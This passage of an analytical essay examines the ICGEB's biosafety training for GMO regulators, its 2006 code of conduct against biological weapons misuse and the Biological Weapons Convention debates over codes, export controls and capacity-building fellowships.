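Tepfer and Ripandelli proposed the following kind of case as a subject for a research seminar. A company wants to sell rice with a gene from another organism that protects it against a weedkiller, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill everything except the crop. The country also has weedy rice, a close relative of the crop that already infests its paddies.

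An assessor first identifies the hazard. Rice pollen can pass the protective gene to weedy rice, and the spray would no longer kill the resulting weeds.

The second step is to estimate how likely this is. Rice mostly fertilises itself, so crosses are rare. To take invented numbers, suppose that one weed seed in 1,000 carries the gene, and that the spray kills 99 per cent of ordinary weeds but no resistant ones. Out of 100,000 weeds, 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones survive, along with all 100 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent in one season. If all the survivors leave equal numbers of seeds and the resistant ones breed true, a second season of spraying raises it to 91 per cent. An assessor therefore has to consider how strongly the spray favours resistant weeds, as well as how often crosses occur.

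The next step is to assess the harm. In this case it would fall mainly on farmers, who would lose yield and the use of a weedkiller. The gene would give the weeds little advantage outside sprayed fields, so damage to wild land is less likely. Tepfer and Ripandelli admit that although researchers can measure whether a gene makes an individual plant fitter, it is much harder to predict whether the whole population of weeds will grow.

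Assessors often combine the two estimates in a grid called a risk matrix. According to ICGEB, the Centre's December 2025 course in Cape Town taught matrices for laboratory security. The same idea applies to crops.

| | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Major harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Likely | Medium | High | High |

With no precautions, resistant weeds are likely and the harm is moderate, so the risk is high. The assessor then looks for controls. Farmers could plant clean seed, alternate rice with another crop, switch between weedkillers and pull up surviving weeds by hand. If most farmers did this, resistant weeds might become possible rather than likely, and the risk would fall to medium. A molecular biologist may be the wrong person to judge whether farmers would do it.

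The last step is to decide whether to allow the GMO. For a GMO arriving from abroad, the Cartagena Protocol gives the importing country 270 days to approve it, approve it with conditions, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Failure to reply does not count as consent. The decision cannot be based on the matrix alone, because a country short of rice might accept a medium risk that a rice exporter would not.

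Something close to this happened in the United States, where farmers began growing a weedkiller-resistant rice in 2002 and resistant weedy rice appeared within a few years. Breeders had produced the crop by inducing mutations, without moving genes between species, so the Cartagena Protocol would not have covered it. An official who has only learned to assess GMOs could miss the same hazard in a plant the law does not cover.

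### Did the training produce working regulators?

No published study seems to have tracked whether the 900 early trainees, or the later ones, went on to work as regulators. The Centre counts trainees and the countries they come from, as it does for its fellowships. The next best evidence is what happened in countries where its Biosafety Group worked, and three African cases differ considerably.

Nigeria had no biosafety regulator until it set up an agency in 2015. In 2019 the agency approved an insect-resistant variety of cowpea, a staple food. Kenya passed a biosafety law in 2009 and created an authority to apply it, but in 2012 the cabinet banned imports of GM food, and the ban lasted ten years. Uganda's parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and a revised one in 2018, but the president sent both back. This left Uganda with scientists who could assess a crop but no law under which to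 approve it for sale.

The cases suggest that trained people are necessary but that politicians decide whether anyone uses their skills. The cases are weak evidence about the Centre, which was one of many trainers. UN agencies, an African Union network and national governments also worked on the same problem. A survey for the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol, also lists a three-month course in Mali for French-speaking Africa and a two-week course in Norway.

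Approvals would be a poor measure of the training, because a well-trained regulator might refuse a crop or ask the company for better data. A more informative test, for which the Centre has had the material since 2005, would be to give former trainees and untrained colleagues the same application with several flaws planted in it and compare how many each group finds.

### Can a promoter train the regulators?

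The Centre exists to spread biotechnology. In a presentation hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, it described its training, funding and advice as "a comprehensive approach to promoting biotechnology internationally". Critics of GM crops can reasonably ask why it should also teach the officials who may have to reject such crops.

A similar worry helped lead the United States to abolish its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Centre's position is less serious, since it licenses nothing and governments make every decision. But it still has influence as a teacher, because officials learn from its courses which harms count, how much evidence is enough, and whether to compare a new crop with farming that does no harm or with the pesticides farmers already use.

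Some of the Centre's arrangements illustrate this worry. At Ca' Tron, the research groups that intended to develop GM plants shared a site with the courses on assessing them. The Gates Foundation, which paid for the African programme, has also funded the development of GM maize for Africa. The Biosafety Group helped governments with public education, including radio spots and videos, in which it is hard to explain a technology without seeming to promote it. In 2007 the Centre announced a workshop, planned for 2008 in Cape Town, on the "risks, benefits and opportunities" of releasing GMOs in Africa. Governments may reasonably consider benefits, but it might be better to leave them out of a course for risk assessors.

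The main reply is that hardly anyone else could do the teaching. Someone who has never made a GM plant may not know where the process goes wrong or which test a company has left out. In a small country, the few people who know this probably work for the national crop institute, which has its own products to defend. An international centre is at least less involved in any particular application. Tepfer and Ripandelli add that scientists who learn how officials evaluate risk can design safer plants from the start.

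The Centre's teaching also counts in its favour, because it doesn't look like an attempt to sell GMOs. Its article database collected research on their possible harms. Its staff wanted seminars on weedy rice and weedy beet, which are awkward subjects for anyone selling GM rice or beet. The online course has a module on social and economic effects, which many developers would prefer regulators to ignore.

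The reply is a good argument for having biotechnologists on the faculty, but a weaker one for letting a single organisation choose the whole faculty and syllabus. GenØk, the Norwegian institute behind the two-week course, called its approach "holistic" and also offered a 300-hour online version. Officials who attended both courses would have heard two views of what a risk assessment should include. The Centre could itself have invited a few well-informed opponents of GM crops to teach, and named the funder of each course in its materials. Accounts by its staff show that it brought in working regulators and outside reviewers, but don't suggest that it invited such opponents.

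## What did its code of conduct ask of scientists?

The Centre's biosafety courses taught officials to judge the risk of accidental harm. To address deliberate misuse, the Centre wrote a code of conduct, a statement of duties for scientists that is usually voluntary and has no legal force. The Board of Governors approved the code in November 2006. It seems to be the Centre's only general statement of what scientists should do to keep their work out of weapons.

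### How the UN came to ask

Slides that ICGEB used in 2007 quote a UN request for the Centre to help the UN Secretariat "reinforce ethical norms" and create codes of conduct, working through scientific societies and institutions that teach skills related to weapons technologies. The slide's heading dates this to a March 2001 cooperation agreement between the UN and the Centre.

That date is almost certainly wrong. The request repeats, nearly word for word, Recommendation 21 of a report on terrorism that the United Nations (2002) issued in August 2002. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, set up the group behind the report in October 2001, seven months after the agreement. The article that the slides quote from the agreement covers the safe use of genetic engineering and the exchange of information on peaceful biotechnology, in accordance with the BWC, but does not mention codes. Whoever made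 the slides probably carried the heading over from one slide to the next. *Biosecurity and Ethics for Life Scientists*, a talk Ripandelli (2008) gave in Johannesburg, quotes the same request without the date.

The March 2001 agreement gave the two organisations a general basis for working together, and the recommendation on codes followed in August 2002. *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, a briefing paper by the University of Exeter sociologist Rappert (2004), reports that the General Assembly and the Security Council endorsed the recommendation. The UN then sent it to all its agencies, and several of them met in Paris in February 2003 to discuss it. The request to the Centre must have come after August 2002, though its exact date is unclear.

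The slides leave out the second half of the recommendation, which said that codes should also "restrict public access to knowledge and expertise" on weapons of mass destruction. This was an awkward request for an organisation whose Statutes oblige it to publish its results. The Centre adopted the part about ethics but not the part about secrecy. Its slides describe the code as an example of self-governance by scientists and reject self-censorship as an aim.

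Governments took an interest in codes partly on their merits and partly because codes were one of the few subjects left that they could discuss without much risk of a quarrel. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added legally binding measures to the BWC. That November President George W. Bush proposed mainly national measures instead, along with a code of ethics for bioscientists. A year later the BWC's parties put codes on their agenda for 2005.

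### From Trieste to Geneva

Arturo Falaschi drafted the code with the Centre's secretariat. He had stepped down as director-general in 2004 but stayed on in Trieste as a scientist. In June 2005 the Centre presented its ideas to a two-week meeting of Biological Weapons Convention experts in Geneva. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, attendees included 82 parties to the treaty, eight international organisations and 23 scientific, professional and industry bodies.

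The experts agreed that scientists needed to know more about biological weapons, but disagreed on who should write the codes. Some wanted a universal code set from above, and others wanted scientists to develop their own, according to the United Nations' *Biological Weapons Convention Expert Meeting Concludes* (2005). They also discussed how to protect whistle-blowers, and whether a code for scientists alone would leave out managers, technicians and transport staff.

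The British chairman, John Freeman, collected participants' suggestions in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Synthesis of Considerations, Lessons, Perspectives, Recommendations, Conclusions and Proposals* (2005). Several are very close to the Centre's ideas. The paper suggests "building blocks" from which others could write their own codes, three layers of codes, an appeal to the individual conscience, and no attempt to define forbidden experiments. It does not attribute the suggestions to anyone, and other participants may have made the same points. But the Centre's presentation probably had some influence, and that may be the most its code achieved outside the Centre.

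The Board received Falaschi's draft in October 2005 and approved it thirteen months later. By then the parties to the BWC had finished their own discussion of codes.

### The five building blocks

The Centre doubted that all countries could agree on a complete code. It offered a "smallest common denominator" instead, in five parts.

Under the part on awareness of dual use, scientists should keep in mind both the benefits of their work and how others could misuse it. Its most important point is that good intentions do not justify ignoring a possible hostile use. This matters because most scientists who contribute to a dangerous result will have meant well.

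The part on good laboratory practice makes safe procedures a moral duty, even where no law requires them, and so treats carelessness as a failure of ethics as well as of training. It otherwise adds little to ordinary biosafety. Its stated aim is to eliminate the risk of unintentional damage, which no laboratory can do.

The longest part of the code covers the demands on individual conscience. Scientists who suspect that someone could put their research to hostile use must raise the matter "at the appropriate level". They must also consider what came before a project and what might follow it, since a harmless experiment can be one step in a harmful series. Anyone who supervises research, or reviews projects or papers, must make sure that the people under them know these principles.

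The code also says scientists should take an oath or make a pledge at the start of their careers, but it does not supply the wording. The 2007 slides reproduce a pledge that the Council for Responsible Genetics, an American group, launched in 1989. Those who sign it promise not to engage "knowingly" in research or teaching that will further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents. The mention of teaching is relevant to a training centre, but an instructor who teaches fermentation rarely knows what a trainee will do with it ten years later.

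The boldest part of the code puts the moral duty to avoid hostile use above every other commitment, including professional and military ones. Many of the governments on the Board employed military scientists, and their governors approved a text under which those scientists should refuse an order to work on a weapon. The governments risked little by approving it, because the code was not binding. But a scientist who refuses such an order in a dictatorship may lose a job or go to prison, and the code offers no legal help, new post or refuge.

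The last part, on education, asks scientists to learn and teach the national and international rules against biological weapons, including the BWC. It also asks them to help the public understand that governments everywhere ought to ban such weapons and punish those who make or use them.

### Three tiers and a test of intent

The Centre wanted codes at three levels. A universal code would set out ethical principles, national scientific bodies would write codes for their own countries, and research institutions would write operational codes for their own laboratories. The building blocks were for the universal level, so they could reasonably leave out practical details such as a telephone number or a reporting form. But the Centre is also a research institution with three laboratories, so under its own scheme it needed an operational code as well. It is unclear whether it ever wrote one.

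The code set limits based on the intent of research instead of listing forbidden experiments. The best argument for this approach is that biology changes quickly. A list from 2006 would have missed the genome-editing tools that came a few years later, and anything not on it might have looked permitted. The BWC's ban also depends on purpose, so it avoids the same problem. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this "general purpose criterion" covers even undiscovered microbes.

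The Centre also argued that individual conscience matters more in biology than in nuclear physics, because a life scientist can understand every step from an experiment to its misuse. This is plausible for a small laboratory but much less so for a large state programme, which can divide the work among many institutes and tell most of the staff that they are making vaccines.

A test of intent has two weaknesses. A dishonest scientist can pass by lying, since other people cannot see intent, and an honest one passes even when the result is dangerous. The virologists behind the 2011 bird flu experiments on ferrets wanted to prepare for a pandemic, and many of their critics never doubted that. The dispute was about whether anyone should do or publish such work at all, which a test of intent cannot settle.

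The code partly recognises this when it says that good intentions are no excuse. The slides call it "necessary" to establish a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable research, but none of the five parts sets one. Freeman's paper suggested a better compromise, in which codes would consider the potential of research as well as its intent and, where appropriate, name some areas of high concern, such as work that makes microbes more harmful or more resistant to drugs. With a short list of warning signs, scientists would have known when to stop and seek advice, without any research being banned.

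### A fertiliser that keeps too well

Suppose a doctoral fellow from Kenya is working in Cape Town on a biofertiliser, a harmless bacterium that helps beans grow. The bacterium dies within weeks in a hot storeroom, so farmers cannot keep a supply. The fellow finds an additive that keeps it alive for a year, but then begins to suspect that the additive might also preserve microbes that make people ill.

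Under the code, the fellow may not dismiss the thought and must raise it at the appropriate level. The fellow should also consider whether the obvious next experiment, trying the additive on other bacteria, would bring the result closer to a weapon. The supervisor must know these principles and pass them on. The supervisor may not drop the matter because a paper is due, since the duty to prevent hostile use takes priority over publishing.

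After that, the fellow has little guidance. The "appropriate level" might mean the supervisor, the biosafety officer, the director-general, the Liaison Officer in Nairobi or the South African police. The supervisor has a stake in the result and will write the fellow's references. The intent test does not help, because everybody involved means well.

Freeman's paper, which came out a year before the Board approved the code, covered most of what the fellow would want to know.

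| The fellow's question | The Centre's code (2006) | Suggestions in Freeman's paper (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter, if I mean no harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Whom do I tell? | "The appropriate level" | A named contact point |
| Is the work too risky to continue? | No threshold | Criteria and procedures for deciding |
| Can I publish? | No guidance | Guidance on publishing and sharing results |
| Who protects me if I report a colleague? | Nobody | Protection for the person reporting and for the people accused |
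| What happens to someone who breaks the code? | Nothing | A procedure to establish the breach, then sanctions |

A sensible supervisor would probably ask a colleague who works on pathogens, learn that similar additives are already in common use, and publish the paper. That would be a good outcome, but it would depend on the supervisor's judgment, and the fellow might have had an equally sensible supervisor without the code.

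The lack of legal force was deliberate, as stated in the slides. It is the easiest gap to defend, since the Centre has no power to make criminal law and most of its members had already accepted the BWC. The lack of a reporting office is harder to excuse. According to the same slides, codes should ensure the "due reporting" of alleged breaches, yet this code assigns nobody to receive reports. The Centre could have named one person at headquarters, outside the research groups, to take concerns from all three Components. The lack of a penalty is harder to defend than the lack of legal force, but easier than the lack of a reporting office. A scientist should not lose a fellowship for honestly misjudging a risk, but probably should for hiding a dangerous project.

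### Critics of codes, and the replies

Codes of conduct had critics well before the Board approved this one. Rappert supported the idea but warned against taking their usefulness for granted. He found that their promoters had many audiences in mind, including scientists who had never heard of dual use, scientists already worried about an experiment, politicians who wanted proof that scientists were acting, and people thinking of starting a weapons programme. A text that suits one audience may be useless to another. The Centre's code is much more useful to scientists who have never considered misuse than to those already worried about an experiment.

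Rappert also distinguished codes that express ideals, codes that educate or advise, and enforceable codes. The Centre's code mostly expresses ideals, though it also does some educating or advising. Biologists generally have no licence to practise, and the risk of losing one is part of what gives doctors' codes weight.

In 2003, a committee of the British House of Commons recommended that research funders and learned societies enforce a code of conduct by denying grants or refusing membership. Some funders and companies had told the committee of their doubts, and it accused those who called a code unworkable of "ducking their responsibility". The Centre was unusually well placed to try the committee's idea because it awards fellowships and grants itself, and could have made the code a condition of both without any parliament's approval.

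A code does not reach a scientist who intends harm, but it can make it normal for colleagues to speak up about what they may notice, such as an odd order for equipment or an experiment that does not fit the project. This only helps if they have someone to tell, which is why the missing reporting office matters so much. In 2006 three arms control researchers, Roger Roffey, John Hart and Frida Kuhlau, proposed an independent international authority to advise scientists who were worried about the use of their work. Their proposal appears in *Developments in Codes of Conduct Since 2005* (2008), a survey by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that services the treaty.

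The same survey contains a reply in favour of the Centre's rule on hierarchy. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, consulted scientists and officials in six cities in 2006 and found that common international rules would help scientists whose employers pressed them to ignore international standards. They could at least point to a text that dozens of governments had approved. This argument seems right for mild pressure in a university but doubtful for a military laboratory.

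Other writers thought codes were worthwhile only alongside other measures. Jeanne Guillemin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology backed codes but stressed that the legal restraint came from the BWC. Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford looked at a Dutch code and concluded that only a well-informed scientific community could do much to prevent misuse. *Promoting responsible science and CBRN security through codes of conduct and education* (2019), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, similarly argues that security education is the foundation for codes.

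The critics are right that a code alone does little. There seems to be no good evidence that one has ever prevented misuse, though such evidence would be hard to find even if codes worked. Defenders of codes are also right that they cost almost nothing. The Centre would need only a page of text and an hour's discussion during a fellow's first week, and the fellow with the fertiliser would then at least recognise the problem.

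### Did anyone use it?

The Centre's slides from 2007 and 2008 explain the code in detail, but do not mention anyone who took the oath, any course that taught the code or any case in which somebody applied it. According to the slides, about 2,000 scientists a year were involved in the Centre's activities. If the Centre had asked all of them to sign from the start of 2007, it could have collected close to 40,000 signatures by now, counting some people more than once. A campaign that large would probably have left public traces.

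The Implementation Support Unit's survey of June 2008 covered codes from international organisations, microbiologists, Korean molecular biologists and the Dutch academy of sciences. It did not mention the Centre's code, though it came out nineteen months after the Board's approval and a month after the talk in Johannesburg. ICGEB wrote about transparency and responsible governance after the Asilomar meeting in 2025 and praised Falaschi's part in the Centre's history, but did not mention the code he drafted.

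The Johannesburg talk appears to be the last clear public sign of the code. Instructors may still hand it out, most obviously to the fellows in pathogen detection and biosecurity. It is unclear whether any fellow ever signed the code or has to read it today, though the Centre could easily answer this. The most likely explanation is that the code faded from view after Falaschi and a few administrators stopped promoting it.

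Two of the host states have since issued their own codes. Italy's national committee for biosafety and biotechnology issued one in June 2010, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center. India's ICMR has published another, which The Hindu reported warns that genetic modification could make microbes more virulent, intentionally or not. These codes fit the Centre's plan for national codes beneath a universal one, but there is no sign that either country started from the building blocks.

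### What governments decided in December 2005

Eighty-seven of the BWC's parties met in Geneva from 5 to 9 December 2005 to decide what to do with Freeman's proposals. They agreed to encourage voluntary codes and left the details to scientists. The Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct* reports that the final text was shorter and weaker than Freeman had wanted, and dropped specific encouragement for governments to put codes into practice. Many countries, particularly developing ones, wanted less detail. China's delegate argued that codes should be national because countries differ in development and in how they manage science. The parties also agreed that codes should not impede discovery or unduly constrain research, according to UN Geneva (2005).

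Some of this caution was reasonable. Few biologists would have liked a code that diplomats had negotiated line by line, and poorer countries had reason to fear that a detailed code would become another excuse to refuse them equipment. As a result, governments praised codes but took on no duty to act on them.

Many delegates preferred to start from the work of the InterAcademy Panel (IAP), a network of national science academies. On 1 December, IAP (2005) had published five principles for scientists writing a code. They covered awareness, safety and security, education and information, accountability, and oversight. Sixty-eight academies had signed before the meeting began. IAP's wording on awareness is so close to the Centre's that one text probably borrowed from the other, or both from a common source. IAP's version had far more reach because it came from academies that many leading scientists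 already belonged to. It had no separate principle that placed conscience above military orders.

Later codes tended to be more practical. The Dutch academy's 2007 code dealt with publication, oversight, access and the shipment of materials. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* compares eight codes and identifies the rules they propose: scientists should routinely assess their projects, change them to reduce risks, document and report those risks, follow regulations, protect sensitive material and data, and train others. The Centre's code covers reporting, regulations and training, but not redesigning experiments or protecting data. The fellow in Cape Town would find the advice on redesign most useful, because leaving out the tests on other bacteria might remove most of the worry without any loss to farmers.

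### The Tianjin Guidelines

The best-known successor is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. China and Pakistan had proposed a code for the BWC in 2018. Shang (2021) describes it as an "aspirational" text that countries and professions would later turn into more detailed codes of conduct and practice, much like the tiered arrangement the Centre had proposed. Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security then developed the Guidelines with scientists from 21 countries, according to a letter to the UN from China (2021). An office of the US State Department supported the American side of the project, according to the Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. IAP, now called the InterAcademy Partnership, helped draft the Guidelines and endorsed them.

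The Guidelines have ten principles, while the Centre's code has five. Both call for awareness, lawful and responsible research, and education. The Guidelines go further on publication and on the duties of institutions, which should set up ways to oversee research and manage its risks. A fellow whose institute followed them could reasonably expect to find a person or committee responsible for this oversight. The Guidelines seem to have no equivalent of the Centre's rule that conscience comes before military duty, which probably made them easier for governments to support. They are voluntary and create no international office or penalties.

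China and Pakistan have tried since 2021 to win the BWC's formal approval for the Guidelines. In a working paper, China and Pakistan (2022) and their co-sponsors said they fully subscribed to the Guidelines. The treaty's parties are now negotiating a package of measures in a working group that can act only by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) encouraged voluntary codes and welcomed the Guidelines as "one of the useful models".

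In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence about the Guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran wanted the group only to "take note" of them. China answered that earlier drafts had said "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The American proposal is odd because the State Department had supported the work, and CBW Events does not record a reason for it. The Guidelines are mild, so the objection may have more to do with China's sponsorship than with what they ask of scientists.

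The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a single government could still keep the Guidelines out of the final report.

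## Did capacity building support the ban on biological weapons?

The parties to the BWC are also trying to create a mechanism, with a committee and a fund, to carry out Article X, the promise of peaceful cooperation. The mechanism is in the same package as the disputed sentence on the Tianjin Guidelines, and is a much bigger item. Many developing countries regard the promise as part of a bargain in which they renounce biological weapons and countries with advanced biology share it with them. The Centre has presented itself for years as one way of keeping the promise.

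The idea of a bargain fits nuclear weapons better than biological ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let a few states keep their bombs, so the others gave something up and could reasonably ask for peaceful technology in return. Zanders (2004), in *A Verification and Transparency Concept for Technology Transfers under the BTWC*, contrasts this with biological weapons, which governments banned for everyone. Because the BWC doesn't let some parties stay armed while others disarm, it is less obvious why any of them should expect something in return.

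Article X probably makes more sense as protection for countries that buy their laboratory equipment abroad, which had reason to fear that the sellers would use the ban as an excuse to withhold biotechnology. The clause against hampering development addresses that fear directly, and most of the later dispute has been about whether the sellers have respected it.

### Who decides what a fermenter is for?

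Suppose a vaccine maker in Tehran orders a 300-litre fermenter from a German company. Germany belongs to the Australia Group, in which about forty governments agree on a list of chemical and biological items that need an export licence. The list includes fermenters of 20 litres or more. German officials would consider the buyer, the stated use and the chance of the machine ending up somewhere else. If they refused the licence, Iran could ask for consultations under Article V of the BWC, but no BWC body could overrule Germany. Germany might decline to give its reasons, especially if they came from an intelligence service.

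Iran and many other developing countries call such refusals a breach of Article X. They object that a group of mostly rich suppliers, which chooses its own members, judges everyone else in private and offers no appeal. They can also cite the treaty's five-yearly review conferences. According to the BWC Working Group's 2025 draft, six of these noted that states should not use Article III, the ban on helping others to get weapons, to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. Three of those six also urged countries with advanced biotechnology to transfer it "on an equal and non-discriminatory basis".

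The suppliers answer that Article III is as binding as Article X, and that a government cannot obey it without checking who is buying. They point out that the same three conferences called for "effective national export controls", so that transfers go ahead only when the treaty allows the intended use. They add that requiring a licence does not prohibit a sale, and that companies sell more readily to countries whose own controls they trust.

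Zanders traces the quarrel to different ideas of security, which developing countries associate with health, food and industry and many advanced countries associate with weapons. The lack of inspections makes the disagreement worse, because an exporter who cannot find out later what happened to a fermenter has to settle every doubt before selling it. Waiting for clearer evidence would not help much, because biological equipment almost never reaches a stage at which it is unmistakably part of a weapon.

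Zanders proposed a solution that would make transfers easier to track. Companies and laboratories would need accreditation, national authorities would supervise them, and an international body would set the standards, monitor the trade and have its own inspectors. An exporter would then have better grounds for approving a sale. But the plan requires much the same kind of organisation that governments failed to create in 2001 and have not created since.

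The wording of the treaty seems to support the suppliers on individual cases, because Article X promises exchange for peaceful purposes and somebody has to judge the purpose. The importers have the better argument about procedure, because a right is weak if the other party can deny it on its own private judgement, without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. Neither side has shown how much difference the controls make in practice. Governments seldom publish refused licences with reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many vaccine projects lost equipment or how many weapons projects the controls delayed.

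India and Norway tried to mediate in Geneva in August 2026. India was a natural choice because it is a leading developing country and joined the Australia Group in 2018. Its delegate spoke of "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. India's proposal borrowed from earlier review conferences and from the parallel article of the chemical weapons treaty. It would give governments a forum to discuss problems with cooperation, submit national reports and share experience. The forum could issue factual reports but would not rule on refused licences.

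Two days later the argument had narrowed to single words. Cuba wanted governments to consider "obstacles" to cooperation, or at least both "obstacles" and "challenges", according to a second United Nations transcript. Under the draft, the forum "should" report on strengthening cooperation. The United States and Germany preferred "may", and Iran apparently wanted "will". The wording mattered because an obstacle is usually something that somebody has put there, and a compulsory report might name the government responsible.

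CBW Events reports that the working group did agree that same day on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, after the mediators reworded it to recall statements from earlier review conferences. That was probably the only text both sides could accept, but it did not settle the dispute, because those conferences had endorsed both positions.

India's delegate named the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side of these talks, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. The Centre's members include Italy from the first group and Cuba, Iran and China from the second. Governments from both sides therefore sit on its Board, and they have continued to approve its budgets while arguing in Geneva. This is probably because the Centre mostly provides skills, which usually need no export licence, and leaves the contested equipment to others.

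### Does the Centre carry out Article X?

In its 2007 slides, ICGEB described Article X as a call for peaceful biotechnology and international scientific cooperation, and added, "This is also the mandate of ICGEB." Three more slides showed the text of Article X next to the Centre's objectives. The first pairing is convincing, since both texts promote cooperation in peaceful biology.

The last pairing is much weaker. The slides match the clause against hampering development with the Centre's roles as a forum for scientists and the focal point of a research network. But that clause limits how governments may apply the BWC, including to exports, and the Centre's courses cannot make a government grant an export licence. Its small grants are not much help with equipment either.

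The Centre also has a legal argument, though it is not explicit in the slides. Article X of the BWC requires states that are able to contribute to do so "individually or together with other States or international organisations". Italy can therefore fairly count the money it spends on a fellowship in Trieste towards this duty. The argument applies to the governments that pay, but it does not show that Germany or Japan, which are not members, have met their duty.

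The Centre is not a BWC body. The parties to the BWC do not appoint its director, approve its programme or receive its accounts, and a state can join either one without joining the other. The Centre's 2001 agreement with the UN mentions the BWC but does not change this.

The Centre therefore does the kind of work that Article X promises, but not in exchange for accepting the ban. A government gets the fellowships because it joined the Centre and pays its share, and it would not lose them by leaving the BWC.

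In recent years the Centre has moved closer to the Convention. Alessandro Marcello, who coordinates its biosafety work in Trieste, attended the August 2025 session of the working group. Afterwards the Centre announced that delegates had affirmed its role, and it offered training for the new cooperation mechanism, according to ICGEB's *In Geneva to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention*. It also holds courses with the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). ICGEB's *Training course on ‘Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity’* describes a five-day, Norwegian-funded course planned for New Delhi in October 2026, open only to applicants already working in a laboratory of at least Level 2.

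### The biosecurity fellowships

The closest connection so far is a set of short fellowships that donors fund expressly to support Article X. Norway's aid agency, Norad, pays for them through the ISU and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, and the Centre shares the cost. The ISU lists the scheme in its database of Article X offers, so Norway can cite it as something it has done to fulfil the article. Britain, which has never joined the Centre, paid for a second round later in 2026.

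| | Norway's round | Britain's round |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 31 March 2026 | 30 September 2026, after a preliminary stage in July and August |
| Who could apply | Nationals of the Centre's member states and of countries that qualify for development aid | Nationals of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Mongolia, Ukraine and Moldova |
| Sites | Trieste, New Delhi, Cape Town and Taizhou | Trieste, New Delhi and Taizhou |
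| Length | 2 months, extendable to 6 | 2 months, extendable to 4 |
| Monthly stipend | €1,500 in Trieste, $1,122 in New Delhi, 16,500 rand in Cape Town, $1,500 in Taizhou | The same, without Cape Town |

Official descriptions of the rounds differ on eligibility and sites. According to ICGEB's flyer, Norway's round gave priority to ICGEB member states and admitted other aid recipients only "exceptionally". The notice from the BWC Implementation Support Unit described the round as open to countries that receive aid and did not mention ICGEB membership. The Unit also listed South Africa as a site for Britain's round, but ICGEB's call did not.

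The scheme's places at the Regional Research Centre in Taizhou, China, are only for scientists from other countries. Taizhou's inclusion means that Norwegian and British biosecurity money can pay for training in a Chinese laboratory, which is unusual while Western governments are wary of biological research with China.

Fellows receive €3,000 for two months in Trieste or €9,000 for six months. The scheme also covers travel, insurance and visa costs. The ISU capped Norway's round at 20 fellows. If all 20 went to Trieste for two months, their stipends would total €60,000, less than the Centre can award to a single laboratory as a CRP grant. This is a tiny contribution to "the fullest possible exchange" among 189 countries.

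Norway sponsored ten fellows in 2025 and planned to sponsor ten more in 2026, according to a separate notice from the BWC Implementation Support Unit. The maximum of 20 may include places that the Centre pays for, or it may have been only an upper limit. The fellows were to start in September 2026 at the earliest, so it is too early to say much about what they achieved.

The subjects cover most of modern biology, including detecting biological threats, tracking pathogens by their genomes, vaccines, drug discovery, gene editing, synthetic biology, industrial bioengineering and the use of AI in biotechnology. The fellows' projects have included work on malaria and on autoimmune and genetic diseases, which is useful but has little to do with weapons. Norway's fellows also receive some training in biosafety and biosecurity. Britain's round went further by letting fellows choose biosecurity, the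 governance of research or the oversight of risky experiments as their subject.

That is a real improvement, because without it a "biosecurity fellowship" could consist almost entirely of ordinary laboratory training. Both calls also require an interest in "Dual Use Research of Concern", the usual term for life-science research whose results others could readily misuse. But their examples, infectious diseases and gene editing, are whole fields, so a candidate interested in gene editing could meet the requirement without ever having thought about misuse.

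The Centre's committee judges applications on the project, the candidate's record and the benefit to the home country, as it does for its ordinary fellowships. Neither call adds a security check or requires the candidate's country to belong to the BWC. Egypt has never ratified the BWC, but an Egyptian virologist would qualify for Norway's round on two grounds, because Egypt is a member of the Centre and receives aid.

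The BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU) also asks parties to the treaty to send it a diplomatic note naming the candidates they endorse. A government outside the treaty has no obvious way to do this, so endorsement might in practice limit selection to candidates from member states. But the Centre's instructions to applicants do not mention endorsement, and it is unclear whether a candidate without one can be selected. For a training course in 2025, the ISU planned to seek the endorsement of national authorities itself, after selecting the participants. Endorsement also shows only that a government approves of a candidate, so it is no safeguard when the government itself is the concern.

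A membership rule would be easy to write, because the UN already uses one. UNODA's *Apply for the Young Women for Biosecurity Fellowship 2025* requires applicants to be citizens of a BWC party. That fellowship is about the treaty and consists of online seminars and a visit to the talks in Geneva. The published rules for two months of laboratory work on pathogens do not require BWC membership.

Limiting fellowships to scientists from BWC member states is the simplest way for a donor to use them to strengthen the convention. Leaving this rule out is still reasonable as health policy. Norway may prefer having an Egyptian or Eritrean scientist learn safe methods among foreign colleagues to keeping that person away, and good disease surveillance in Egypt protects its neighbours whether or not Egypt has ratified the convention.

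### A committee with a budget and a fund without one

The proposed mechanism would connect capacity building to the ban. Under the October 2025 draft, which negotiators have since revised, only parties to the BWC could propose projects, and the projects would have to be consistent with the bans on having biological weapons and on helping others to get them. A Steering Group of 20 countries would choose among the proposals and combine them into a single programme. All the parties would then approve or reject the whole programme at their annual meeting, so no government could block a rival's project without blocking the rest.

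Under the draft, a country on the Steering Group should not take part in discussing its own proposal. The Centre's Statutes have no such rule for its governors. The draft would also require each country that received help to submit a final report, but it does not provide for anyone to check whether a recipient is keeping to the ban.

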